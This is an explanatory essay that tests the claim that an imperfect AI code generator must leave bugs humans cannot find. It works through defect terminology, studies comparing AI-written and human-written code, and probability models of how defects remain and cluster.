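# Does an imperfect code generator guarantee bugs that humans cannot find?

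## The argument and the terms it uses

Programmers look for mistakes by running a program on trial inputs and reading one another's code, but few expect to find them all. AI systems now write code on a large scale. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft say AI writes 25 to 30 percent of their new code. It also reported that Amazon's cloud division had used AI to modernize 40 million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, for Toyota, and that a group of AI agents at the AI company Anthropic had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks.

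Volumes like these are the raw material of a statistical argument. Its conclusion is that a system which writes almost every line correctly will still leave mistakes that people cannot find. In steps:

1. A generator (whatever writes the code, here usually an AI system) makes mistakes at an average rate of p per line.
2. The generator writes N lines.
3. The code then contains about pN defects. A defect, or bug, is a place where the code does not do what it is meant to do, whether or not anyone has noticed.
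4. Tests and human reviewers find a share d of those defects, and programmers repair them. About pN(1 − d) remain.
5. No check finds everything, so d stays below 1, and for a large enough N some defects almost certainly remain.
6. Humans cannot find the ones that remain.

Suppose a generator gets 99.99 percent of its lines right, so that p is 0.0001, and writes a million lines. The expected number of defects is 100, which is the average over many such programs, so any one of them may have more or fewer. If the checks catch 90 of every 100 defects, a figure picked only for illustration, the expected number remaining is 10. To bring that number below one, the checks would have to catch more than 99 of every 100. With 40 million lines, as in the Toyota project, the same error rate gives 4,000 expected defects, and the checks would have to miss fewer than one in 4,000.

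The argument applies to human programmers as well as machines. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued, about human programmers, that a large program has so many components that each must be very nearly certain to be correct for the whole to have any real chance of being correct. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, applies this to AI and calculates that if 1,000 modules are each 99.9 percent likely to be correct and their errors are independent, the whole system has a 37 percent chance of being correct. Meyer also explains that a small error rate that is acceptable elsewhere is a problem in programs, because the parts rely on one another and the errors compound. By contrast, an AI system that reads medical images is worth having if it errs less often than the best doctors, and a translation with a few mistakes is better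 than none.

### Who argues this way

In August 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier described an AI system that introduced a bug while refactoring code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does (Schneier, 2025, *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*). While moving a block from one file to another, the AI replaced the word "break", which ends a loop, with "continue", which starts the loop's next round. This turned a statement that should have logged an error into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. In a comment under the post, a reader named David Leppik wrote that language models are very good at large refactorings and change hundreds or thousands of lines with over 99 percent accuracy. He added that 500 changed lines probably contain one or two bugs, "But good luck finding them!"

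One or two in 500 is an accuracy of 99.6 to 99.8 percent. Leppik offers the figure as an impression and cites no measurement for it. His version of the argument hardly needs a large N, because he worries about how people behave when there are few defects. The model does a week's refactoring in under a minute, and an hour then seems to the programmer like enough time to spot any bugs. When another reader suggested automated tests as the remedy, Leppik replied that the AI had probably written or updated the tests too, though perhaps not for every error-handling case. He added that both humans and language models write tests with subtle bugs that bypass the logic the tests should exercise.

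De Moura's argument is about scale. He is the chief designer of Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks, and his essay is in part a case for such proofs. His main example is Heartbleed, a defect in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. One person introduced it, it survived two years of code review, and it exposed the private communications of millions of users. De Moura estimates that AI now produces code a thousand times faster, while the defences are the same ones that missed Heartbleed. He gives no error rate, but his argument doesn't depend on one. He also grants that most critical software works today because engineers test and review it. He fears that the hours available for checking will not grow with the code, and that people who find AI-written code good enough most of the time will stop reading it carefully.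 In terms of the steps above, N rises and d falls, which makes his argument stronger than the multiplication alone, where d is fixed.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives the largest numbers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he compares controlling a superintelligent system to building a perpetual motion machine. He says people would have to create the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Later he says that mathematical verification might bring confidence to 99.9 percent, and more resources would bring it closer to 100, but it would never get there, and a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century will still run into a problem. Such a system would make about three billion billion decisions, so even an error rate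 of one in a billion billion would produce about three errors.

Yampolskiy counts decisions made while the system runs, whereas Leppik and de Moura have lines of code in mind. Running a finished program that nobody alters adds no new defects; it can only expose existing ones. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify small programs of this kind, but he is talking about systems that keep learning and rewriting their own code, where each change can introduce an error. His reasoning therefore fits the generator, which makes a new choice with every line, better than it fits an ordinary program the generator has finished.

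Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disagrees with all three in *The zero-days are numbered*. After searching the browser's code with an AI model, it claims that the defects are finite and that defenders can soon find them all.

### Defects, failures and checks

Whether code is defective depends on what it is for. A specification is a statement of what a program is supposed to do; it can be a formal document or a loose understanding among the people who asked for the program. Here is a function, in the language Python, that is supposed to report whether a year is a leap year:

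```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The two-line function returns true for every year divisible by four. In the calendar, however, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100 and has a defect when judged against the calendar. It still gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, and a program that handles only those years could run for decades without trouble. If the specification covered only those years, the same code would have no defect.

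A failure occurs when running code visibly does the wrong thing because of a defect. Here that happens when somebody enters 2100, perhaps as the last year of a long lease. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the field's standard vocabulary. It calls a defect a "fault" and describes it as dormant until it puts part of the system into a wrong state. It adds that many wrong states never reach the user. It also recognises failures in which the program follows its specification but the specification described the job badly. Checking code against its specification will not catch failures of this kind.

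A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, such as Heartbleed. The missing century rule is probably not a vulnerability, although a defect that is harmless in one program can be exploitable in another.

Testing means running code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the specification requires. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute, counted in lines, branches (the alternative paths through the code) or conditions. Two tests of the leap-year function, one for 2024 and one for 2025, execute every line and pass. They reach 100 percent coverage but miss the defect, which only three years in any 400 expose. A programmer could test all 400 years, but most code has far too many possible inputs for that. Dijkstra calculated that exhaustively testing a single circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers would take more than 10,000 years, and concluded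 that tests can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none.

The other common check is code review, in which people read the code, usually before they accept it into the main program. A reviewer can catch bugs that a test misses. For example, someone who knows the calendar might notice in seconds that the century rule is missing.

Engineers usually measure mistakes in code by defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). AcaWiki's summary of the computer scientist Tony Hoare's 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* gives a crude estimate of 1 to 10 errors per thousand lines of professionally written code. The generator in the worked example, at 99.99 percent accuracy, makes 0.1 errors per thousand lines. By the summary's rough estimate, it is ten to a hundred times better than the professionals of the 1990s, but it still leaves 100 defects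 in a million lines before anyone checks them.

The p in the argument is the number of defects divided by the number of lines. This rate is a convenience, and it includes defects that don't sit in any particular line. The leap-year function, for example, is wrong because a rule is missing. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) gives a harder case, the Spectre vulnerability of 2018, in which pieces of hardware and software that were each correct combined to let attackers read secret data.

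### Three conclusions that need different evidence

The six steps conflate three claims: that some defect remains, that the remaining defects matter, and that humans cannot find them. Any of these could be true without the next.

Evidence for the first claim requires measuring how often the generator errs, how much code it writes and what share of its mistakes the checks catch, then determining whether the mistakes are independent or tend to cluster. This is the easiest of the claims to support. It is also the least alarming, because it was true of large programs long before AI systems wrote any of them.

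Showing that the remaining defects matter requires knowing how often each one causes a failure and how much harm the failure does, not just how many defects there are. Aitel and Geer distinguish hazards from risks. A web server flaw that looks serious in isolation is a hazard, but it poses no real-world risk if the network configuration or another layer of protection keeps an attacker's data from ever reaching it. Meyer sorts programs by what is at stake. A demonstration for investors may crash on some inputs because the presenter can avoid them, but such crashes are unacceptable in a flight control system.

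*How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) shows that a program can be full of defects and do little harm. Computer scientists had predicted that errors would make large software collapse. In a passage that the computer scientist John Regehr quotes, Hoare conceded that the problem had proved far less serious. He wrote that of several thousand deaths that researchers had reliably attributed to dependence on computers, software errors explained only about ten, most of them from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment. Hoare credited ordinary engineering practice, including design review, targeted tests and the steady removal of errors from products already in use. His evidence concerns human-written software up to the mid-1990s, so it cannot settle how AI-written code will behave.

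Lex Fridman, interviewing Yampolskiy, questions the same step, objecting that getting a system to do something its developers did not intend is a long way from getting it to hurt billions of people. Yampolskiy answers that damage is proportionate to what a system can do, so a system able to affect all of humanity could do damage on that scale. If he is right, even one remaining defect might matter enormously. But he is assuming that the system is that powerful, and neither p nor N measures a system's power.

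The claim that humans cannot find the remaining defects needs evidence about what reviewers and testers actually find, with how much time and with which tools. The arithmetic in steps 1 to 5 yields only defects that people did not find, but step 6 concludes that people cannot find them. The best-known examples do not support that conclusion. Reviewers missed Heartbleed for two years, and then people found it. Somebody also traced the swapped "continue", though only after it had crashed a system. Yampolskiy remarks in the same interview that "We can only rule out bugs we find", which is a fair point about certainty, but a defect that nobody has found yet may be quite easy to find.

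The claim is easier to defend if it says that humans cannot find all the bugs. Each defect in a program may be one that some competent person could find, even if no group of people will ever find them all. Meyer gives one reason to expect this of AI-written code in particular, namely that language models produce the most likely answer, so their faulty programs tend to look right. Another reason is the volume of code. Anyone who knows the calendar can find the century error in the function above when they have only those two lines to read, but they may never get to it if they have a week to read a million lines.

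## How many defects AI systems put into code

Nobody measures p, the generator's error rate, directly. That would take a complete specification for a large body of AI-written code, plus a way to find every place where the code departs from it. Anyone who had such a method could use it to repair the defects, which would settle the question. Researchers therefore count things that are easier to detect, and every such count depends on both the generator's error rate and the defects that the counting method misses.

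### What researchers count

The easiest counts to get come from static analysers, which inspect code without running it and print a warning wherever they find a pattern that often signals a problem. They can check millions of lines, but many of their warnings are about untidy code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that a single rule produced about 47 percent of all warnings on human-written Python. The rule flags code that uses parts of an object that programmers conventionally treat as private, and developers often do this on purpose. Analysers also miss tidy code that does the wrong thing, such as the leap-year function that lacks its century rule.

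Other studies count the issues that people or automated tools raise when they review a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the main program. Reviewers can catch wrong logic, which analysers mostly can't. They also object to names and layout, and the total depends on how thoroughly they review.

In a benchmark, researchers give the generator programming tasks, run tests on the programs it writes, and count the tasks it fails. A failed test is much better evidence of a defect than a warning, but a program with twenty defects counts as one failure, the same as a program with one. Passing the tests is poor evidence that the program has no defects, because benchmark tests are often weak.

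The remaining option is to count defects confirmed after the code is in use. These defects are real, but the count omits those that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones the argument is about. It also requires tracing each repair back to the change that introduced the bug, which is error-prone. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) tested an AI-based method for this on the Linux kernel. The method scored up to 0.86, where 1 means no wrong or missed identifications, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier method. Some of its errors occurred because the bug was introduced in a different file from the one repaired.

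### Older models against human programmers

Cotroneo and colleagues took 507,044 human-written Python and Java functions from GitHub and had each of three AI models write a version of every function from its description. The models, all old by now, were ChatGPT (the 2023 version, gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers then checked the human and AI versions using static analysers with the style and documentation rules switched off.

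Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 functions in C, where programmers manage memory by hand. For C they replaced ChatGPT with gpt-oss-20B, another OpenAI model. The table gives total warnings, with the approximate number per thousand lines in brackets, estimated from the average function lengths they report.

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
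|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 429,247 (118) | 185,110 (95) | 319,643 (198) | 574,916 (279) |
| Java | 202,129 (65) | 161,056 (81) | 242,437 (144) | 123,180 (81) |
| C | 224,585 (30) | 190,828 (47) | 277,955 (141) | 239,334 (68) |

The human code had more total warnings than the model's code in five of the nine comparisons. It had more warnings per line in only one, the comparison with ChatGPT in Python, and that result depends on the rule about private members of objects. Without that rule, the human figure falls from 118 to about 62 warnings per thousand lines, while ChatGPT's barely changes.

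The totals and the rates lead to different conclusions because the AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on inputs. If so, these omissions are defects too, like the missing century rule, and no analyser counted them. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions. Improta and colleagues state that they did not measure whether any of the code was correct, since nobody has tests for nearly 800,000 arbitrary functions.

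The human code here drew 30 to 118 warnings per thousand lines, but Hoare estimated that professional code has only 1 to 10 errors per thousand lines. Unless his estimate was much too low, most of these warnings do not mark places where the code does the wrong thing.

### Code that developers kept

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied AI code that developers had put to use. They searched GitHub for comments that credit a tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment described. They matched each piece with up to two pieces of human code from the same project, taken from before its first known use of AI. The human code was in the same language and, where possible, of similar length.

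The analyser CodeQL raised fewer alerts on the AI code than on the human code, 10.04 per thousand lines against 13.56. Much of that gap comes from two categories of unused or ineffective code, which made up 51.0 percent of the human alerts and 44.6 percent of the AI ones. Without them, the rates are roughly 5.6 for the AI code and 6.6 for the human code. For high-risk alerts, the two groups were practically equal, at 0.514 and 0.52.

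CodeRabbit reached the opposite conclusion. It sells a tool that reviews code, so it gains if customers think AI code needs more reviewing. Its *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 pull requests that AI had helped to write with 150 that it took to be human work, and counted 10.83 issues per AI pull request against 6.45. Readability issues showed the largest difference and were more than three times as common in the AI group. Issues of logic and correctness, which concern whether the program does the right thing, were 75 percent more common. The company's sponsored follow-up on Stack Overflow, *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, puts these at 194 per hundred AI pull requests, or 1.94 of the 10.83 issues in each, which is less than a fifth.

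### Why the studies disagree

CodeRabbit's headline figure is per pull request, so longer pull requests would raise it even if every line were equally good. Evidence on whether AI pull requests are longer is mixed. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a sample of 41 changes by an AI tool called OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human changes in the same projects. A difference that large would be enough to explain CodeRabbit's result. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no significant overall difference in length between AI and human pull requests that were merged (accepted into the main program).

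The studies also count defects at different stages. Cotroneo and colleagues checked uncorrected output, CodeRabbit counted issues in pull requests, and Mao and colleagues examined code that developers had already chosen, edited and kept. In the terms of the argument, the figure from Mao and colleagues is closer to p(1 − d) than to p. All three results could be true if AI code starts out with more problems and developers then reject or repair enough of it.

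Studies of code that developers kept may undercount the defects AI systems produce, because they leave out rejected work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* gives some support for this. Developers accepted about 85 percent of the human pull requests, but the estimated chance of acceptance was 63.9 percent for the AI tool Cursor and 43.0 percent for the AI tool Devin. In one project, a developer wrote of an OpenAI tool's contribution, "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and later closed the pull request unfinished. However, *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined AI agents' bug repairs that developers had accepted, and found that high acceptance rates and quick decisions did not consistently go with better code.

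Developers also choose which tasks to give AI tools. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that the most common were documentation, updates to outside libraries, and tests. A low defect count on such work is weak evidence that the same tool would add few defects to a payment system.

The human side of these comparisons is uncertain too. CodeRabbit treated a pull request as human if it found no sign of AI, and admits that some may not have been. This error could be large. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and only 3.3 percent of them came from the tool's own account. A study that searched only for such accounts would have counted the rest as human. Such mislabelling makes the two groups look more alike than they are. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) avoids part of the problem by analysing only changes whose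 records explicitly name an AI tool, and comparing the code before and after each one. This method leaves out unlabelled AI code.

Studies still disagree about Python and Java. Improta and colleagues found that every model produced more functions with security findings than the human programmers did, while Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in AI code. The two teams used different analysers on different code, and I don't expect a simple rule about which languages are safe for AI to hold up.

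### From task success to an error rate

A benchmark score looks nothing like a defect rate, but simple arithmetic turns one into the other. Suppose a generator succeeds on 90 percent of tasks that each need 200 lines of code. If every line has the same chance p of containing a defect, errors are independent, and one defect is enough to fail the task, then a success requires 200 good lines in a row:

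(1 − p)^200 = 0.9

Solving this gives p = 1 − 0.9^(1/200), which is about 0.0005. That is an accuracy of 99.95 percent per line, or about 530 defects in a million lines. By the same calculation, the 99.99 percent generator of the worked example would have to succeed on 98 percent of 200-line tasks. David Leppik's impression of one or two bugs in 500 changed lines corresponds to success on only 45 to 67 percent of such tasks.

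The defect rate that a benchmark score implies depends as much on the length of the tasks as on the score. Improta and colleagues cite scores of 88 to 92 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with tests. In their own study, that model's Python functions averaged about seven lines. If the HumanEval solutions are about as long, a 90 percent score implies a p of 0.015, or 15 defects per thousand lines. That is almost thirty times the rate that the same score implies for 200-line tasks.

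Several of the assumptions are doubtful. One misunderstanding can put several defects into the same program, so a failed task may contain more defects than the formula assumes. Weak tests can also count defective programs as successes. They usually miss security holes, because most tests check that a program does its job, not that an attacker can't make it do something else. Both problems make the true p higher than the estimate. But a task may also fail because its description was ambiguous or the generator ran out of time. The formula then counts a defect that isn't in the code, which makes the estimate too high. The result is best read as a rough order of magnitude for code of the same kind and length as the benchmark's.

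### The human baseline

A rate of 530 defects per million lines is good by human standards. Hoare's estimate for professional programmers comes to between 1,000 and 10,000 per million. On the same assumptions as before, a professional at those rates would write 200 lines without a defect between 13 and 82 percent of the time.

Hoare's figure is thirty years old, and the newer figures for human code measure something different. Mao and colleagues found 13.56 analyser alerts per thousand lines of human code. Excluding unused code leaves about 6.6, which is within Hoare's range. This could easily be a coincidence, since the alerts include false alarms and miss most logic errors. Still, none of these figures suggests that p is near zero for human code, so AI may affect this part of the argument mostly through the number of lines written.

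### Newer models, and agents that check their own work

Improta and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. They gave it 600 tasks from a collection they had built from the older models' failures. Its functions were nearly as long as the human versions in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. Its code drew 933 warnings, against 947 for the human code. Adjusted for length, it drew about 15 percent fewer warnings than the human code in Python and about 23 percent more in Java and C.

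This is close to parity on tasks chosen because earlier models did badly on them. Some of the apparent progress may come from that choice. The earlier models failed some of these tasks by chance, so a new model could do better on them without being better in general.

In a smaller check within the same study, Improta and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20B the same tasks for which ChatGPT had written 1,000 Python functions and 1,000 Java functions. The newer model's code drew more warnings than ChatGPT's in Python and about as many in Java, so a later release date did not by itself reduce the number of warnings. Its functions were also longer, which accounts for an unknown part of this result.

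In all of these trials, the models had one attempt and could not run their code. Coding agents run their code, read the error messages and try again, so they should leave fewer defects per line, at least of the kind that produces an error message. None of the studies here measures this by comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without running its code.

The nearest evidence comes from Khosravani and Mockus, who tracked AI agents' changes to real projects up to late 2025. Developers later undid 1.1 percent of Claude Code's changes, compared with 1.6 percent of human changes in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17 and 0.90 percent. Developers undid OpenHands' changes more often than human ones, at 1.38 compared with 1.03 percent. Khosravani and Mockus also found that when a human fixed a bug in a file, an AI tool had made the previous change to that file only 0.33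 to 0.56 times as often as the tools' share of all changes would predict.

Khosravani and Mockus take this as evidence against the idea that AI changes systematically introduce more defects, but they rightly avoid claiming that the tools cause fewer. If people and agents tend to work on different files, then when a human repairs a file, the previous change to it will usually have been made by a human, however good or bad the agents are. The agents also did different work from the humans. Among Claude Code's changes, 55.4 percent had descriptions that mentioned fixing bugs, compared with 41.8 percent of human changes.

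Mao and colleagues found less favourable results over a similar period. AI and human changes looked much alike for the first week, but within 30 and 90 days the AI code had needed more follow-up editing and was slightly more likely to need a fix. A minority of cases accounted for most of the extra work. The study's sample was mainly code that programmers credited to ChatGPT and similar chatbots. If agents leave fewer defects than chatbots, that could explain the contrast with Khosravani and Mockus, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

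### Security defects

Claude Opus 4.8's code had about as many ordinary warnings as the human code, but more security problems. Its code had at least one security finding on 30.2 percent of the 600 tasks, compared with 22.7 percent for the human versions. The gap was widest in Python, where 7.5 percent of Claude's answers had a high-severity finding, compared with 1.5 percent of the human ones. A common type was command injection, in which an attacker hides operating system commands in what should be ordinary data. Claude's Python code had 26 such findings and the human code had 8. There was no clear difference in high-severity findings in Java and C.

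In the other two comparisons, AI code also did worse relative to human code on high-risk or security issues than it did overall. In Mao and colleagues' data, AI code had about a quarter fewer alerts than human code overall, but no real advantage in high-risk ones. CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many issues overall in AI pull requests as in human ones, and up to 2.74 times as many security issues, though the gap in readability was larger still.

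This does not show that security improves more slowly from one model to the next, because no study here follows a series of models on the same tasks. One small comparison suggests the opposite, since gpt-oss-20B produced fewer vulnerable functions in both languages when it redid ChatGPT's, though it drew no fewer ordinary warnings. In the older C results, the human code had 13,565 high-severity findings and each model's code had between 5,941 and 11,491, but most of that difference came from the models writing less code. Per thousand lines, the rate was about 1.8 for the human code, 1.5 for gpt-oss-20B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder.

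## From an error rate to a number of defects

Multiplying an error rate by a number of lines gives an average number of defects, but the argument's conclusion, that some defect almost certainly remains, is a claim about probability. Deriving that probability from the average requires an assumption about whether the generator's mistakes depend on one another.

### If every mistake is independent

Suppose that every line has the same chance p of containing a defect, whatever happens on the other lines. One line is free of defects with probability 1 − p, two lines with probability (1 − p)^2, and N lines with probability

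(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

where e is the constant 2.718. The approximation is close when p is small. For Meyer's 1,000 modules, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the left side is 36.77 percent and the right side is 36.79 percent. In the worked example, pN is 100, so the chance that the generator writes the whole program without a defect is e^(−100), which is less than one in 10^43.

The number of defects follows the binomial distribution, which also describes how often a biased coin lands heads in N tosses. When p is small and N is large, the simpler Poisson distribution is nearly identical. For an average of m defects, it gives the chance of exactly j defects as

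e^(−m) × m^j / j!

Its standard deviation is the square root of m, so if the average is 100, nearly every program has between 70 and 130 defects.

Testing and review fit into the same formula. A line keeps a defect only if the generator makes a mistake there, with probability p, and the checks then miss it, with probability 1 − d, so the chance per line is p(1 − d). The number of residual defects again follows a Poisson distribution, now with mean m = pN(1 − d), and the chance that none remains is e^(−m). If some defects are much easier to find than others, d is the average over all of them, and the result still holds as long as finding or missing one defect does not affect whether the next is found.

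Here are the results for a program in which the generator leaves 100 defects on average:

| Share of defects found (d) | Expected number remaining | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 97% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The generator is equally imperfect in every row, and the checks always miss something, yet the chance of a clean program ranges from practically zero to 99 percent. An imperfect generator and imperfect checks therefore don't guarantee that a defect remains. The probability depends on m, the expected number of defects remaining. If "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent, then the chance of a clean program, e^(−m), must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least about 3. For 99 percent, m must be at least about 4.6.

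Someone who wants to be 95 percent sure that no defect remains needs m to be about 0.05 or less. When m is between 0.05 and 3, no one can be nearly certain either that a defect remains or that none does.

The threshold also gives the size of program at which the argument starts to work:

N ≥ 3 / (p(1 − d))

If p is 0.0001 and d is 95 percent, the threshold is 600,000 lines. If d is 99.9 percent, it is 30 million. A project the size of Toyota's, at 40 million lines, would still exceed that, with four defects remaining on average and a 2 percent chance of none. If p is 0.0005, roughly what a 90 percent success rate on 200-line tasks implies, both thresholds are one-fifth as large.

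So the fifth step of the argument is mathematically correct. If p and d stay fixed, a large enough N makes a residual defect almost certain. But every real program has a particular size, and if the generator's error rate falls tenfold, a program can be ten times as long before a residual defect becomes almost certain. That length would be shorter if people check less carefully as the volume of code grows, as de Moura worries they will.

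### If one mistake brings others with it

Mistakes in code often have a common cause. Suppose a generator writes a payment system and treats every amount as dollars when the specification means cents. It may repeat the mistake in every function that handles money. If it reads the specification correctly, none of those defects occur. The average number of defects per project could be the same as if the mistakes were independent, but most projects would have none and a few would have many.

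Statisticians often describe such counts with the negative binomial distribution. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents it as a Poisson distribution whose mean is itself random. Applied to code, each project first draws its own error rate from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over the positive numbers. The generator then makes mistakes independently at that rate. A clustering parameter k sets how unequal the rates are. For an average of m defects, the chance of none is

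(1 + m/k)^(−k)

and the variance is m + m²/k, compared with m for the Poisson. When k is very large, the two distributions are the same. When k is small, most projects draw a rate near zero and a few draw a very high one. Researchers already use this distribution for software. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021), for example, chose it because many packages were likely to have no security issues at all.

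If 5 defects remain on average, as in one row of the table, and k is 0.1 for the whole output, the chance that none remains is 51^(−0.1), or about 67 percent, compared with 0.7 percent under independence. The projects that do have residual defects average about 15 each.

Chip makers ran into the same problem. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, recounts that engineers once used e^(−m) for the chance that a chip has no faulty component, where m is the average number of faults per chip. By 1964 they knew that this formula was far too pessimistic for large chips, and they later traced the error to the way faults cluster on the silicon wafer. The industry moved to the negative binomial formula, with a clustering parameter typically between about 0.3 and 7. With an average of 5 faults per chip and a parameter of 0.3, 42 percent of chips would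 have no faults.

The value of 0.1 for code is therefore extreme by the standards of chip-making, and it is only an illustration. Chip makers can estimate the parameter by counting faults on thousands of chips. Researchers would need a full count of the residual defects in many finished programs to do the same for a code generator, and they do not have one.

The checks can have a common cause of error too. Imagine that in nine projects out of ten the checks find all 100 defects. In the tenth they find only half, because whoever wrote the tests misread the specification in the same way as the generator. The average d is 95 percent and the average number of defects remaining is 5, but 90 percent of the projects have none.

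### Clusters inside files

Clustering inside files has a much smaller effect. Suppose first that a program of 1,000 files has the same average of 5 residual defects, and that some files are harder to write than others and so have higher means. The chance that one file is clean is e raised to minus its own mean. Multiplying these chances for all the files adds up the means, so the chance that the whole program is clean is still e^(−5), or 0.7 percent. This holds even if ten difficult files account for the entire risk.

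If each file's rate is instead random and independent of the others, with k equal to 0.1 and a mean of 0.005 defects, a single file is clean with probability 1.05^(−0.1), or 99.5 percent. All 1,000 files are clean with probability 1.05^(−100), or about 0.8 percent. A clean project is less likely here than when one draw sets the rate for the whole output, because it requires 1,000 favorable draws instead of one.

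Much tighter clustering within files would change this. With k at 0.001 for each file, the 5 defects would typically be in one or two files, and the chance of a clean program would rise to 17 percent. If defects come in independent batches of s, the chance of none is e^(−m/s), so reaching the threshold takes three expected batches rather than three expected defects. For batches of ten, that is an average of 30 residual defects. Because a longer program has more files and batches, this kind of clustering only moves the threshold to a larger N. A common cause that affects the whole output is different because it may remain a single cause however long the program grows.

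Real programs probably contain both kinds of mistake. Suppose that of the 5 expected defects, 2 come from a shared misunderstanding and 3 are unrelated slips. The slips alone keep the chance of a defect-free program at 5 percent or below. So a common cause can weaken the argument only if it accounts for nearly all residual defects.

### Where engineers have found defects

There is good evidence that the defects engineers find are bunched together. In 2000, Fenton and Ohlsson published defect counts for each module (a separately managed piece of the program) in two releases of a telephone switching system. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of a mobile switching system from the telecommunications company Ericsson. They compared their results with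 the original results and with those of an earlier repeat by Andersson and Runeson. All three studies call defects "faults".

| Study | Pre-release faults in the worst 20% of modules | Code in those modules | Post-release faults in the worst 10% of modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 60% | 30% | 80–100% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 63–70% | 25–39% | 59–74% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63–80% | 23–32% | 39–62% |

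The last column mixes different measurements. Fenton and Ohlsson included faults from the first year of operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only faults from tests at the customer's site, and they left out modules with no reported faults, which makes the faults look more evenly spread than they were.

In *Identifying fault-prone files in large industrial software systems*, Weyuker and Ostrand summarise a decade of similar work on 170 releases of nine systems. They tried to predict which files would have the most faults, and in every case the files they picked contained most of the faults.

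Concentration of this kind barely affects the argument. If a fifth of the modules reliably have two thirds of the faults, their means are higher and those of the other modules are lower, but the total is unchanged. In the Ericsson data, reviewing the few worst files would not have been enough to clear a program of faults. Modules with 22 to 43 percent of the code contained 80 percent of the post-release faults in the five releases, but the last few faults were scattered so widely that covering all of them required modules with 50 to 92 percent of the code.

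These counts include only faults that somebody found, so the clusters may partly reflect where people looked. The blog post *Percentage of methods containing no reported faults* (2025) suggests a related explanation for the common claim that 80 percent of reported faults come from 20 percent of the code. Computers may spend 80 percent of their time running that 20 percent, so its mistakes are found first. The post models mistakes as scattered evenly through the code, but the models are untested for lack of suitable data.

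The studies also disagree about whether a module with many known faults has many more still to be found. In Fenton and Ohlsson's two releases, 93 and 77 percent of the pre-release faults were in modules that later showed none. Testers could have worked hardest on those modules and removed their faults. In both repeat studies, however, modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards. Galinac Grbac and colleagues suggest that differences in testing effort might explain the disagreement, but none of the three studies had data on that effort. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how tightly undiscovered defects cluster.

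### Why the line is a poor unit

The argument uses lines because they are easy to count. But some defects, like the missing century rule, are omissions that don't belong to any particular line. When a generator leaves out error handling, its p goes up partly because N goes down.

Other defects involve several places in the code at once. According to *Percentage of methods containing no reported faults*, only about half of faults lie within a single method, a function belonging to a larger piece of code. For the other half, every function may look reasonable when read alone. The number of ways parts can clash grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs clashed, a program ten times as large would have about a hundred times as many such defects, and a p measured on small programs would be far too low for big ones. Programmers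 restrict which parts may affect one another, so the real growth is probably slower.

Copied code has the opposite effect. If a generator writes one faulty block and pastes it into 20 files, there are 20 defects but only one mistake. The Ericsson engineers filed a separate report for each faulty location, so they would have counted 20. An estimate of the chance that the program has no defects should count the mistake only once.

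This kind of copying resembles a classic model in probability theory, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as an urn of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another of the same colour. If a black ball stands for a fault, each fault makes the next one more likely, and in the limit the model produces the negative binomial distribution. A generator that imitates the code already in a project could behave similarly, repeating good habits in one project and bad ones in another.

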